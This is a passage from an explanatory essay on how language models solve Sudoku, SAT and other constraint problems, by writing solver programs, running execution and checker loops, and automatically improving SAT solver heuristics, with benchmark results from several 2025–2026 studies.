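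  (all_different([x[r,c] | c in 1..9]));
constraint forall(c in 1..9)          % columns
  (all_different([x[r,c] | r in 1..9]));
constraint forall(a, b in 0..2)       % blocks
  (all_different([x[3*a+i, 3*b+j] | i, j in 1..3]));

solve satisfy;
```

The program doesn't specify how the solver should search. *Solving a corn puzzle with CP-SAT*, a blog post by the programmer patrick (2026), gives a CP-SAT version with the same structure, using one variable per cell and an all-different rule for each row, column and block. In the same post, patrick asks Claude to solve a 3D-printed puzzle in which pieces have to cover a corn cob exactly. He expected a backtracking program, but Claude chose CP-SAT without being told to. Claude did need help with the shapes of some pieces, so the difficulty was in describing the puzzle correctly.

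Now suppose the model leaves out the constraint for the blocks. On an empty grid, the solver could return 1 to 9 in order in the first row and shift the digits one place to the left in each row after that:

```
1 2 3 | 4 5 6 | 7 8 9
2 3 4 | 5 6 7 | 8 9 1
3 4 5 | 6 7 8 | 9 1 2
```

In the solver's grid, no row or column repeats a digit, but the top-left block contains three 3s. About $5.5 \times 10^{27}$ filled grids obey the row and column rules, and about $6.7 \times 10^{21}$ of them, or roughly one in 830,000, also obey the block rule. The solver's grid satisfies every constraint in the program, so the solver reports success exactly as it would for a valid Sudoku.

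Other errors are easier to notice:

| Error in the program | Result on a proper puzzle |
|---|---|
| A missing bracket | A syntax error |
| Digits limited to 1–8 | "Unsatisfiable", because nine cells need nine digits |
| An invented rule that each diagonal has nine different digits | "Unsatisfiable", unless the solution happens to obey it |
| One clue copied wrongly | "Unsatisfiable" or a wrong grid |
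| No rule for blocks | A full grid, usually wrong |

If the model omits a constraint when it translates the problem, the solver can return a false solution, and if the model invents a constraint, the solver can miss a true one. When a Sudoku is known to have a solution, an "unsatisfiable" result is a sign of a bug. The same result doesn't reveal an error in a 3-SAT problem, because the original formula may be unsatisfiable.

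A checker with the full Sudoku rules would reject every wrong grid in the table. But for a new problem stated in words, someone first has to write the checker, which requires a second correct translation of the problem.

### How often is the first translation right?

CP-Bench, from 2025, tests translation on 101 problems described in ordinary language, including Sudoku, sports schedules and the traveling salesperson problem. A model writes a constraint program, and the benchmark runs it. Because a problem can have many correct programs, the benchmark checks the solution instead of the code. The solution must satisfy a hidden reference program and, for optimization problems, be as good as the best solution.

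In the original tests, single attempts got up to 65% of problems right with Python libraries and about 50% with MiniZinc. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) expanded the set to 164 problems, and the best single attempts reached 75% in Python and 57.3% in MiniZinc. A plausible reason for the gap is that models have seen far more Python during training, which would make the same problem harder to translate into MiniZinc even if its constraints are shorter there.

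Extra computation raised the best score to 91%. The researchers tried adding similar solved problems to the prompt, using reasoning models, and asking the model to review its own program. They also had it write several programs and chose one that gave the most common solution. Voting helps with occasional mistakes, but not when the model misreads the same sentence every time.

One correct solution doesn't prove that a program is correct, because the solver may happen to return a solution that satisfies a constraint the program left out. The expanded benchmark therefore includes several data sets for 23 of the problems. Accuracy was significantly lower when programs also had to give correct results on hidden data.

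People also make these errors. Szeider (2025), in *CP-Agent*, reviewed the original 101 problems and found 31 ambiguous descriptions. One used the term "magic square" when the task was to find a magic sequence. He also corrected 19 of the reference programs, ten with extra constraints that rejected valid solutions and nine with logical errors. So the benchmark sometimes marked a correct translation as wrong.

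### Running the program and revising it

Szeider designed CP-Agent to improve on single attempts by using a simple loop. The model writes Python code, runs it, reads the result or error message, and repeats this until it saves a final program. Variables and functions stay in memory between runs, so the model can build a program in pieces and test each one. Its instructions for constraint problems take up fewer than 50 lines, and an earlier version with about 800 lines did no better.

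The model can use an error message from the solver to correct its translation. In one task, it had to replace letters with digits so that an addition of 20-digit numbers was correct. Its first program treated each number as a single variable, which was too large for the solver and caused an error. The model then rewrote the addition column by column, with a separate variable for each carried digit, and the solver found the answer.

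Another task is the puzzle of a farmer who has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time. It resembles the River Crossing puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*, where models had to produce the moves themselves. Here the model wrote variables for the positions of the boat and each passenger at each step, and constraints for the start, the end, the boat's movements and the pairs that can't stay together without the farmer. The solver then found the sequence of moves.

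With Claude Sonnet 4.5, CP-Agent solved all 101 benchmark problems in each of three runs. It averaged 52 seconds per problem and ran code between one and 28 times. The Sudoku among them took about 2,000 output tokens and 39 seconds. GPT-6 Astra averaged more than 28,000 tokens on Sudoku-Extreme without tools. These are different puzzles, but a harder Sudoku needs only different clues in the same program, so the tokens and time needed for translation barely depend on how much search the puzzle needs.

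The perfect score isn't directly comparable with the earlier results on CP-Bench, where the best method reached about 70%. Szeider clarified the ambiguous descriptions and specified the output format before testing the agent, which would have helped single attempts too. The loop's success rate also varied by model, from 80% to 100% in a test of six models on ten problems. Two of the models failed the hardest problem, a basketball schedule with nine kinds of constraint, in all three runs.

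Adding more structure sometimes hurt performance. When Szeider gave the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 a tool for keeping a to-do list, it succeeded in 45 of 60 runs on 20 hard problems, down from 52 without the tool. It also used more tokens and took longer.

### Checkers written by the model

Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, tried to catch the errors that running a program doesn't reveal. Their system, published in May 2026, uses several copies of the same model:

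1. Three copies each write a MiniZinc program.
2. Three more each write a checker in Python. They work from the description alone, so they can't copy mistakes from the programs.
3. The system runs each program and returns any error message, with up to four repairs. It then applies the checkers to the solution. If most of them reject it, the model decides whether to change the program or dismiss the complaint.
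4. Three further copies compare the programs and the checkers' results, and vote for a program.

Song and Cohen switched parts of the system on and off to see what each contributed. These are the shares of their 100 test problems solved, averaged over three runs:

| Setup | Qwen3-Next | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One program, no repairs | 47.7% | 22.0% |
| One program, up to four repairs | 69.0% | 41.3% |
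| Three programs with repairs, most common solution | 78.0% | 64.3% |
| The same, with checkers but no final vote by the model | 77.7% | 63.7% |
| The same, with a final vote but no checkers | 78.7% | 65.0% |
| Full system | 82.3% | 67.0% |

Most of the improvement came from repairing programs and writing more than one. Starting over often worked better than further repairs, because a model tended to repeat an early mistake. Checkers helped only when the model could also weigh their results in a final vote. Together, the checkers and the vote added about three or four points, though some of that gain could be luck, since there were only 100 problems.

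One reason the checkers didn't help more is that they were often wrong. When Song and Cohen ran them on correct reference solutions, the checkers rejected 15% to 26%, depending on the model. If three checkers each wrongly reject 25% of correct solutions, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will still reject about 16% of correct solutions. Checkers written by the same model probably share some misreadings, which makes voting less useful. The model was even less reliable when asked to criticize a program, rejecting 28% to 73% of correct programs.

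Wrongly accepting a solution is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one, because nothing warns the user. If the model leaves the rule for Sudoku blocks out of the program, it may also leave it out of the checker, which will then accept a grid that breaks the rule.

CP-SynC also treats "unsatisfiable" as an error that the model has to repair. That works on this benchmark, where every problem has a solution, but it would be a bad rule for 3-SAT because the model might remove a correct constraint from an unsatisfiable formula to get a solution.

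The full system improved all five models that Song and Cohen tested, but the gains varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 67.0%, up from 48.3% with the best CP-Bench workflow, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 84.3% to 86.3%. Stronger models get more programs right at the start, so the scaffold has less to repair.

### How rewording changes the program

A description can change the program even when the underlying problem stays the same. Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, tested this with Sudoku and ten problems from CSPLib, a well-known public collection. They first moved each problem to a new setting, and then added a misleading or irrelevant sentence. Each model had one attempt per description, and the researchers judged by hand whether its program represented the intended problem. The table gives the number of correct programs out of 11:

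| Description | Claude 4 | GPT-4 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| New setting | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| New setting and added sentence | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The new setting for Sudoku was a chessboard on which queens attack only queens with the same clothing. All three models handled this version, and GPT-4 recognized it as a form of Sudoku. The models failed when told to "maximise" the clothing on the board, because they turned the task into an optimization problem.

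The wrong programs contained all three kinds of error:

- **Omitted.** In a scheduling problem, the models left out the rule that different people have to make the visits. The researchers had changed the setting and removed some redundant arithmetic.
- **Misread.** A factory has to make a certain number of each type of car. When the cars became knapsacks, all three models used one total for all types together.
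- **Invented.** A sentence mentioned that misaligned cuts might make some panel arrangements impossible. Claude 4 and GPT-4 added constraints for this, although the description gave no details. R1 noticed that the details were missing and added nothing.

Running the knapsack program would not expose its error, because a schedule with the right total but the wrong mix of knapsacks still satisfies the program. An execution loop like CP-Agent's would catch the error only if the model checked the solution against the problem description.

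Memory probably explains part of the drop. When Pellegrino and Mauro showed the models the first half of each original description, the models could often complete the rest, including for the car problem. A model may therefore respond to a familiar problem by reproducing a program it has seen, which doesn't help when new wording hides the resemblance. Explicit formulas made the models more robust. The description of the all-interval series stated the mathematics directly, and all three models got that problem right in every version.

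The last row of the table probably overstates the problem, because some of the added sentences change how a reasonable person would understand the task. In one, a coordinator wanted research teams to be as interdisciplinary as possible. The researchers counted adding a constraint for this as an error, but a human expert might well have added one or asked what the coordinator meant. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that their versions may not all be equivalent. The second row is better evidence, though the test is small and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

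### Correct programs can still be slow

Two correct programs for the same problem can take very different amounts of time to run. The Sudoku program above has 27 all-different constraints. A model could instead write a separate "not equal" for each of the 810 pairs of cells that must differ. Both versions allow the same grids, but the solver deduces less from separate pairs and may have to guess more.

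In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (August 2026), Voboril and Szeider tested whether a language model could make such improvements itself. The agent received a correct constraint program and three small sets of data. It wrote alternative programs, tested them and selected one, usually within six to ten minutes. Three of the 15 optimization problems were new, so the agent couldn't recall a better program for them.

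The researchers ran the agent ten times on each problem, tested every selected program on ten new data sets, and compared the quality of the best solutions found within 60 seconds. The new program did better in 1,028 of 1,500 comparisons (68.5%), equally well in 181 and worse in 281. In the other ten, it found no solution in time. Typical gains were about four times as large as typical losses.

The gains depended heavily on the original program. Solutions improved by 56% on average for a new problem about matching students with mentors, but not at all for a standard knapsack problem, probably because the usual program was already good. Voboril and Szeider had also removed symmetry-breaking constraints from the original programs, so the gains might be smaller for programs that an expert has already tuned.

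Most of the agent's benefit came from testing several programs and keeping the best one, rather than from repeated revisions. A single rewritten program beat the original in 64 of 150 test cases. Choosing the best of five independently written programs, with the same tests, raised this to 101. The full agent, with its repeated revisions, averaged 102.8.

The tests also caught a subtle error. One problem asks for a fixed number of items with the largest total distance between them. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the program selects item $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $b_{ij}$ be 1 if it counts the distance between items $i$ and $j$. An early version linked them with three constraints:

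$$b_{ij} \le s_i, \qquad b_{ij} \le s_j, \qquad b_{ij} \ge s_i + s_j - 1.$$

The first two constraints let the program count a pair only if it has selected both items. The third forces it to count every such pair. The agent deleted the third, reasoning correctly that because all distances are positive, the optimal solution would count every selected pair anyway. But a solver that runs out of time returns the best solution it has found so far, which may leave out some selected pairs and so give too low a total.

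The test detected this by checking the new program's solution and total against the original program, which rejected them. No solution in the 1,500 final comparisons failed the same test. Passing the test doesn't prove that two programs are equivalent, because a new program that excludes some of the best solutions could still return valid ones.

This test also needs an original program that is already correct. A model that starts from a description in words has no such program to compare with. If the first translation of a Sudoku leaves out the rule for blocks, a faster version can leave it out too and still pass the test.

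## What changes when the model writes or improves the search program?

When a language model writes a search program, it works out the method once, and a computer then carries out every step exactly. In a controlled test on very hard search problems, six models scored about 18% when they reasoned in text and 70% when a computer ran their programs. Most of the remaining failures were programs that ran but gave wrong answers, or that took too long. Models can also speed up expert-written SAT solvers, though the gains may shrink or disappear on other kinds of problem.

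### A short Sudoku solver

This program, in simplified notation, solves any proper Sudoku:

```
solve(grid):
    if no cell is empty: return grid
    cell = the empty cell with the fewest candidates
    for each digit in candidates(grid, cell):
        grid[cell] = digit
        if solve(grid) returns a grid: return that grid
        grid[cell] = empty
    return "no solution"
```

candidates(grid, cell):
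    return the digits 1 to 9 that do not yet appear
        in the cell's row, column or block
```

After placing a digit, `solve` calls itself on the new grid. If a call reaches a cell with no candidates, it has nothing to try and returns "no solution". The previous call then empties its cell and tries the next digit. The computer keeps track of the unfinished calls, which may be dozens deep.

A model that searches in text has to write out each of these steps, which could take about 32,000 tokens for a hard puzzle even with the fewest-candidates rule. The program is roughly 150 tokens long, however many puzzles it has to solve. At GPT-6 Astra's average rate, attempting the whole Sudoku-Extreme test set in text would take about 12 billion tokens and cost about $600,000, and the model would still fail on about a third of the puzzles.

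The approach dates from 2022, when Gao and colleagues proposed program-aided language models (PAL). The model writes its reasoning as a Python program, and an interpreter computes the answer. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested how much this still helps a later model, GPT-4o. On school-level word problems, GPT-4o scored higher when it reasoned in text (94.6%) than when it wrote Python (87.7%), partly because programs can miss facts that the wording only implies. When the problems contained numbers of up to seven digits, it scored higher with Python (75.7%) than with text (69.1%).

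The gain was much larger on logic-grid puzzles, where clues determine, for example, who lives in which house with which pet. GPT-4o solved 28.2% of them in text and 38.1% by writing Python. Its score rose to 71.7% when the prompt included one worked example that turned each clue into a constraint and left the search to a library. Without the example, the model tended to write its own step-by-step procedure. Much of the gain therefore probably came from not having to design the search, although any worked example might have helped. The text score apparently comes from a public leaderboard, so the prompts may also have differed.

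### The same program, run by a model or by a computer

Writing code could help because the model might think more clearly in code, or because the computer might carry out the steps more reliably. In *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by adding a condition in which the model wrote a program and then worked through it in text. They tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks. Six of the tasks, including route planning, were NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case.

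| Method | All tasks | NP-hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model reasons in ordinary language | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| Model writes a program and works through it in text | 17.4% | 16.8% |
| Computer runs the same program | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Writing the program made almost no difference until a computer ran it. In 33.1% of cases, the computer got the right answer from a program and the model got a wrong one. The reverse happened in 1.6% of cases. The difference between the two gives the whole advantage of running the code:

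$$33.1\% - 1.6\% = 31.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

These figures also imply that the models worked through only about a third of their own correct programs to the right answer. This matches the Tower of Hanoi failures, where models knew the method but could not carry out a long series of moves.

The 70% on NP-hard tasks may be partly due to existing solvers, because the programs could use PuLP, a library that passes optimization problems to such solvers. The average over all tasks is also hard to interpret, because every method scored 0% on ten tasks, including sorting. These models can write a sorting program, so a mismatch in the answer format is a more likely explanation than a failure to find the algorithm.

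The six models are also fairly weak by late-2026 standards. In a smaller test of 350 problems, GPT-5.4 solved 149 in text and 175 when a computer ran its code. Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to judge because its published scores, 53% in text and 78% with code, leave out 20 of the text results and 212 of the code results, apparently because the scoring program could not read them. If these count as failures, the model solved 174 problems in text and only 107 with code.

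Of the six main models' failed programs, 70% ran to the end but gave a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% contained syntax errors and 9% ran out of time. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote slow programs more often, and 32% of its failures were timeouts.

### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

Access to code can even lower a model's score. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*, let ordinary models alternate between writing text and running Python, with at most ten rounds per problem. One task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target:

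| Model | Text only | With code | With code and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 22% | 13% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 27% | 99% |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 95% | 38% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 5% | 47% | 100% |

A short program can try every combination in Countdown, so the models without examples probably often failed to write one or use it properly. The examples were the models' own solutions to practice problems. DeepSeek V3 scored 15% with examples chosen only for their high scores, and 72% with examples that had also helped it solve other practice problems.

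On logic-grid puzzles, code and examples raised DeepSeek V3's score from 51% to 78%. The reasoning model R1 scored 87% without code, and it also did better on Countdown. But across all eight tasks in the study, using code and examples was 10% to 81% more token-efficient than using the corresponding reasoning models.

Shojaee and colleagues barred tools from their puzzle tests for a different reason. They argue that standard programs for such famous puzzles are probably in the models' training data, so a model that writes one has not shown that it can reason. This is a fair objection to using code as a test of reasoning, but it does not matter to someone who only wants the puzzle solved. If they are right, code will probably help less on puzzles without a standard program.

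*PuzzlePlex* supports this. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzlePlex*, used puzzles with no published strategies and had each model write 32 programs for each one. These are average scores, from 0 to 1, on single-player puzzles of normal difficulty:

| Player | Playing in text | Average program | Best of 32 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
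| o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.52 |

A typical model-written program did worse than the same model playing in text, where it also got feedback on its moves. For two of the three models, the best of the 32 programs did better than playing in text, but finding it requires scoring all of them. Programs that Long and colleagues wrote by hand scored 0.83, so the puzzles were suited to a program. Each model's scores are very uncertain because they vary so much between puzzles.

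None of these comparisons includes standard Sudoku or 3-SAT. Both are among the most familiar search problems in programming, so code should have close to its largest advantage on them.

### Programs that finish with a wrong answer

A model that writes code can either design the search itself or describe the constraints for an existing solver. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared the two on 100 kinds of scheduling, packing and puzzle problems, with 4,577 instances in total. Each program had 256 seconds per instance:

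| Model | Search method | Correct | Wrong | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | its own | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | CP-SAT | 70% | 8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | its own | 61% | 10% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | CP-SAT | 72% | 10% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | its own | 29% | 19% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | CP-SAT | 44% | 8% | 48% |

All three models did better with the solver CP-SAT, but for different reasons. GPT-5.3-Codex gave fewer wrong answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro more often finished in time with an answer in the right format. For 42 of the 100 problems, a valid solution counted as wrong if it was not the best possible.

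Asking for a faster program typically gave speedups of only 3% to 12%, and many instances became slower. With CP-SAT, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers fell from 44% to 37%. Wang and colleagues call this the "heuristic trap", in which the model tries to save time by replacing a complete search with an approximate one or by adding a limit that it has not proved. For example, if a scheduling program assumes that ten days are enough when the job takes eleven, the solver will quickly and wrongly report that no schedule exists. The models also tended to add their own time limits until the researchers forbade it.

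### What a correct program guarantees

The short Sudoku solver tries every candidate for the cell it chooses and never places a digit that conflicts with one already in the grid, so it is sound and complete for every puzzle whose clues obey the rules. These properties don't guarantee speed, since a version that takes the cells in a fixed order has them too but needs about 2,000 times as many guesses on hard puzzles.

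A program that works on a few examples may still be wrong. Suppose a model leaves out the line `grid[cell] = empty`. The program tries 1 in some cell, which forces a 2 elsewhere in the same row, and then reaches a dead end. It goes back and tries 2 in the first cell, but the other 2 is still in the grid, so it can return a row with two 2s. R1 made the same kind of error in text when it kept using a value of $x_3$ that it had already undone. The faulty program still solves every puzzle that naked singles can finish, because it never has to undo anything, so a test on easy puzzles would miss the bug.

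The correct version also accepts some invalid grids. Given a full grid with two 5s in the same row, it returns the grid unchanged, because it checks only the digits it places. A separate checker would catch both of these wrong grids, but it would not catch a program that wrongly reports "no solution". Catching that error takes a proof or a second, trusted solver.

### Rewriting parts of a SAT solver

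Writing a basic solver is much easier than improving the best ones. Most of the practical gains come from changes to a solver's heuristics, the rules of thumb that decide which variable to try next or when to restart. A poor heuristic can slow the solver down, but it won't make an answer wrong as long as the rest of the solver's logic is correct.

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoModSAT, which automates such changes. Leading solvers such as Kissat are too long and intertwined for a model to edit easily, so AutoModSAT modifies a simpler, purpose-built clause-learning solver with seven replaceable functions. For each family of formulas, the system first identifies which functions are worth changing. DeepSeek-V3 then writes new versions, and further prompts are used to evaluate the code and repair errors.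 The system has a budget of 50 requests for new heuristics. It times each new version on the formulas and keeps it if it is faster.

One rewritten function decides when to restart. It uses a score for each learned clause, the number of different choice levels its literals come from, where a high score suggests that the search is going badly. The function keeps two running averages of this score $L$:

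$$\text{fast} \leftarrow 0.9\,\text{fast} + 0.1\,L, \qquad \text{slow} \leftarrow 0.99\,\text{slow} + 0.01\,L.$$

If the fast average is more than 1.2 times the slow one, the solver restarts completely. If the ratio is between 1.0 and 1.2, it restarts partially. Suppose both averages are 10 and the next clauses all score 20. After two of them, the ratio is 11.9/10.2, or about 1.17, so the solver restarts partially. After the third, the ratio is 12.7/10.3, or about 1.23, so the solver restarts completely. Sun and colleagues warn that the model produced constants such as 1.2 without explanation.

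They measured performance by PAR-2, the average running time when each unsolved formula counts as twice the time limit. With $N$ formulas, a limit of $T$ seconds and $U$ formulas unsolved,

$$\text{PAR-2} = \frac{(\text{total time on solved formulas}) + 2TU}{N}.$$

On 11 families of formulas, AutoModSAT improved this score by an average of about 40% over the solver it started from, and by more than 30% over the standard versions of Kissat and CaDiCaL, another leading solver. In a fairer comparison, against versions whose settings a program had tuned for each family, AutoModSAT had the best score in eight of the 11 families.

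AutoModSAT's clearest defeat was on a family of problems called Zamkeller, where the tuned version of Kissat did far better. Most of Kissat's gain from tuning came from switching off two kinds of preprocessing. AutoModSAT could not find this improvement because the switches are not among its seven functions.

The improved solvers worked well on other formulas from the same family but generally did not carry over to different families, as expected when a system tunes each solver for one purpose. Six of the 11 families also contain only 20 or 21 formulas, so a heuristic could easily fit their peculiarities.

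### SATLUTION's improvement cycle

SATLUTION, a system from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, lets models change an entire solver. Yu and colleagues gave it the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition, and it repeated the following cycle 70 times:

1. **Plan.** One Claude model studies the code and earlier results, and writes down a proposed change and the improvement it expects.
2. **Code.** A second Claude model edits the solver and fixes any errors that stop it from compiling.
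3. **Check.** The new solver has to run correctly on 115 simple formulas, and then on harder ones with known answers. A program tests every solution it returns, and a proof checker verifies its certificates for unsatisfiable formulas.
4. **Measure.** A solver that passes runs on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. With 800 computers working in parallel, this takes about an hour.
5. **Learn.** The results go back to the planning model, and the system turns new kinds of failure into written rules for later cycles.

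The checks were necessary because eleven versions crashed on some formulas, four failed the correctness checks, and nine were much slower. In an early trial without the researchers' initial rules, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight more produced much worse solvers. Some of those solvers stopped early and predicted that a formula was satisfiable.

The choice of measure also affected the solvers. When the feedback emphasized the number of formulas solved, the models concentrated on unsatisfiable formulas. Once the feedback included PAR-2, they focused on solving satisfiable formulas faster.

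Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 400 formulas from the 2025 competition, which the system had not used. The three best SATLUTION solvers solved 347, 345 and 344. The competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331. The researchers ran this comparison themselves on faster computers than the competition's, which is why the winner solved more than its official count of 327. Comparing SATLUTION's 347 with that official count would exaggerate its lead of 13 formulas.

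This is good evidence that the improvements were not just fitted to the 2024 formulas. It is less clear what produced them. The models added more than 10,000 lines of code, and the changes depend on each other so closely that Yu and colleagues could not test them one by one. People also did important work, writing the initial rules, the evaluation program and much of the checking process.

A solver that passes the checks may still be wrong on some formulas, but each answer can come with its own evidence, either a solution or a certificate, so a user does not have to trust the 10,000 new lines of code. There is no similar protection for speed, because a solver can be faster on 400 test formulas and slower on the formulas a particular company needs to solve.

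### Coding agents and new instances

*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) shows how easily such gains can disappear. The study tested coding agents, which can edit files, run programs and revise their work, on five optimization problems, none of them SAT or Sudoku. The agents developed their programs on one set of instances, and the researchers tested the final versions on another set, usually with larger instances.

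One task was to improve an expert program for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The program keeps a population of routes and combines them into better ones. The table shows how much longer its routes were, on average, than the best known:

| Program | Development: up to 19,402 cities | Test: 21,215 to 47,608 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 300 routes | 0.371% | 2.241% |
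| Original, 100 routes | 0.022% | 0.014% |
| Improved with GPT-6 Astra | 0.003% | 0.073% |
| Improved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.005% | 0.020% |
| Improved with Kimi K3 | 0.006% | 0.014% |
| Improved with GLM-5.3 | 0.008% | 0.051% |

All four agents greatly improved on the original program, but reducing the population size from 300 to 100 also greatly improved it on the test instances. No agent beat that single change there, although all four had beaten it during development. GPT-6 Astra's version fell from first among the agents to last, mostly because it did poorly on the two largest instances. Without the comparison to the smaller population size, the study would have seemed to show a major advance in the algorithm.

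The agents did better on a factory scheduling problem. Three of them wrote programs from scratch whose schedules were, on average, slightly shorter than the best bounds supplied with the benchmark, while an expert-written program's schedules were about 2% longer than those bounds. On more complicated problems, the agents' own programs produced valid but inefficient solutions. In glass cutting, the best one wasted 18.7% of the material, compared with 5.3% for a program based on a competition winner. In truck loading, the best one's costs were about 22% above the reference, compared with 0.4% for the expert program.

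A program that produces valid solutions in every development run can also fail to do so on new instances. In a task to schedule maintenance on a power grid, the program that GLM-5.3 had improved produced valid schedules in all 45 development runs but in only 38 of 45 test runs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's version fell from 45 to 34, and Kimi K3's from 44 to 27. The expert program that the models started from also fell, from 39 to 24, so the test instances were harder.

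## What changes when a checker or search loop directs the model?

A language model can solve more puzzles when it proposes the values and a program around it checks them, stores the board and decides when to go back. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 84 grid puzzles. The model solved 17 when it had to give the whole solution at once, and 47 when it could make moves, check the board and start over. For Sudoku and small 3-SAT formulas, though, a solver can find the values without the model, and some systems of this kind already include a solver.

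### Tree search around a model

Srivastava and colleagues gave a 9×9 Sudoku with 45 empty cells to two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The ordinary version filled 12 of the cells. The reasoning version filled 28, then lost track of the board when it tried to backtrack. A search program can prevent this failure because it can store every earlier board exactly and restore any of them.

Long (2023), in *Large Language Model Guided Tree-of-Thought*, built a Sudoku system on this idea. In its simplest form it works as follows:

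1. The program shows the model a partly filled board and asks it to fill only a few more cells.
2. A checker tests the new board against the rules of Sudoku.
3. If the board breaks a rule, the program goes back to the previous board and asks again. If not, it stores the new board and continues from there.
4. If the model has tried $C$ continuations of a valid board without reaching a solution, the program abandons that board and goes back one step further. The designer sets $C$ in advance.

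The search ends when the board is full and valid, or when the program reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

The fourth step is needed because a board can obey every rule and still have no solution. Suppose a row in a 4×4 puzzle contains 1, 2, 3 and an empty cell, and the column of the empty cell already has a 4. No digit repeats, so the checker accepts the board, but no digit fits in the cell. A classical solver would immediately detect that the cell has no candidates. Long's program abandons the board only after the model has failed $C$ times.

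This search is sound because the program checks every board before accepting it. However, it is incomplete because the model may never propose the right digit, whereas a classical solver tries every candidate.

In Long's experiments, the loop significantly raised the success rate on Sudoku. Long also argues that extra rounds let the system solve problems that need more computation. That is true, but extra rounds have the same limit as longer written reasoning. A polynomial number of rounds, each taking polynomial time, still adds up to polynomial time, so if P and NP differ, such a loop can't solve every 3-SAT formula.

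The model can also judge the boards itself. In *Generating Chain-of-Thoughts with a Pairwise-Comparison Approach* (2024), the model fills one or two cells at a time and then picks the better of two boards. In one prompt, the model is instructed to consider whether each digit could appear exactly once in every row and column. A few lines of code can find repeated digits more reliably. The model's judgment could be more useful for choosing between two boards that break no rule yet, although a solver could also make that choice.

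### Self-criticism and outside checks

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general version of the loop for planning problems. The model writes a complete plan, outside programs check it, and any problems they find go into the next prompt. The loop ends when all of the programs accept the plan, so the plan's correctness depends on the programs and not on the model.

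They keep the checking outside the model because they doubt that a model can check its own work. As Kong and colleagues summarize the argument, a model checks its answer with the same learned shortcuts that produced it, so it's likely to miss the errors those shortcuts caused.

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) compared self-checking with outside checking, using GPT-4 on the 24 game, graph coloring and planning. Performance collapsed when the model criticized its own answers and improved significantly when a correct outside program checked them. Most of the improvement remained when the program only rejected wrong answers and the model tried again, so detailed criticism added little.

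A short calculation shows how self-criticism can make things worse. Suppose each attempt is right with probability $p$, and the critic accepts a right answer with probability $a$ and a wrong one with probability $b$. If the model keeps trying until the critic accepts, the final answer is right with probability

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

Take a model that is right 20% of the time:

| Critic | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Final answers that are right |
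|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checker | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Fairly good critic | 90% | 30% | 43% |
| Bad critic | 30% | 60% | 11% |

More attempts don't improve the last two figures, because the loop stops at the first answer the critic accepts. A critic that accepts wrong answers more readily than correct ones produces worse results than using no critic.

GPT-4 is an old model, and today's reasoning models catch some of their own mistakes while they write. They still miss easy ones, such as the repeated digits in 12 of GPT-6.1 Sol's Sudoku-Extreme grids. There seems to be little reason to rely on a model's own check for Sudoku or for a 3-SAT assignment, because an exact check takes very little computation.

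### What a checker alone buys

A checker catches wrong answers without making a single attempt better. With a checker, GPT-6 Astra would still have solved 34 of its 50 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but the user would have received none of its ten wrong grids, which matters if someone is going to act on the answer.

The checker also makes it safe to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability

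$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54% of its Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. If each attempt at a puzzle had an independent 54% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed about 90% of the time, but retrying would not help if that chance were zero.

The 90% is too optimistic, because 54% is an average over puzzles of very different difficulty. A model may solve some of them nearly every time and others never. Here are three ways to get the same average:

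| Chance of solving each puzzle | One attempt | Three attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% for every puzzle | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| 95% for 40% of puzzles, 50% for 32%, zero for 28% | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| 100% for 54% of puzzles, zero for the rest | 54% | 54% | 54% |

Any variation between puzzles lowers the result of retrying, since the second attempt goes mostly to puzzles that are hard for the model.

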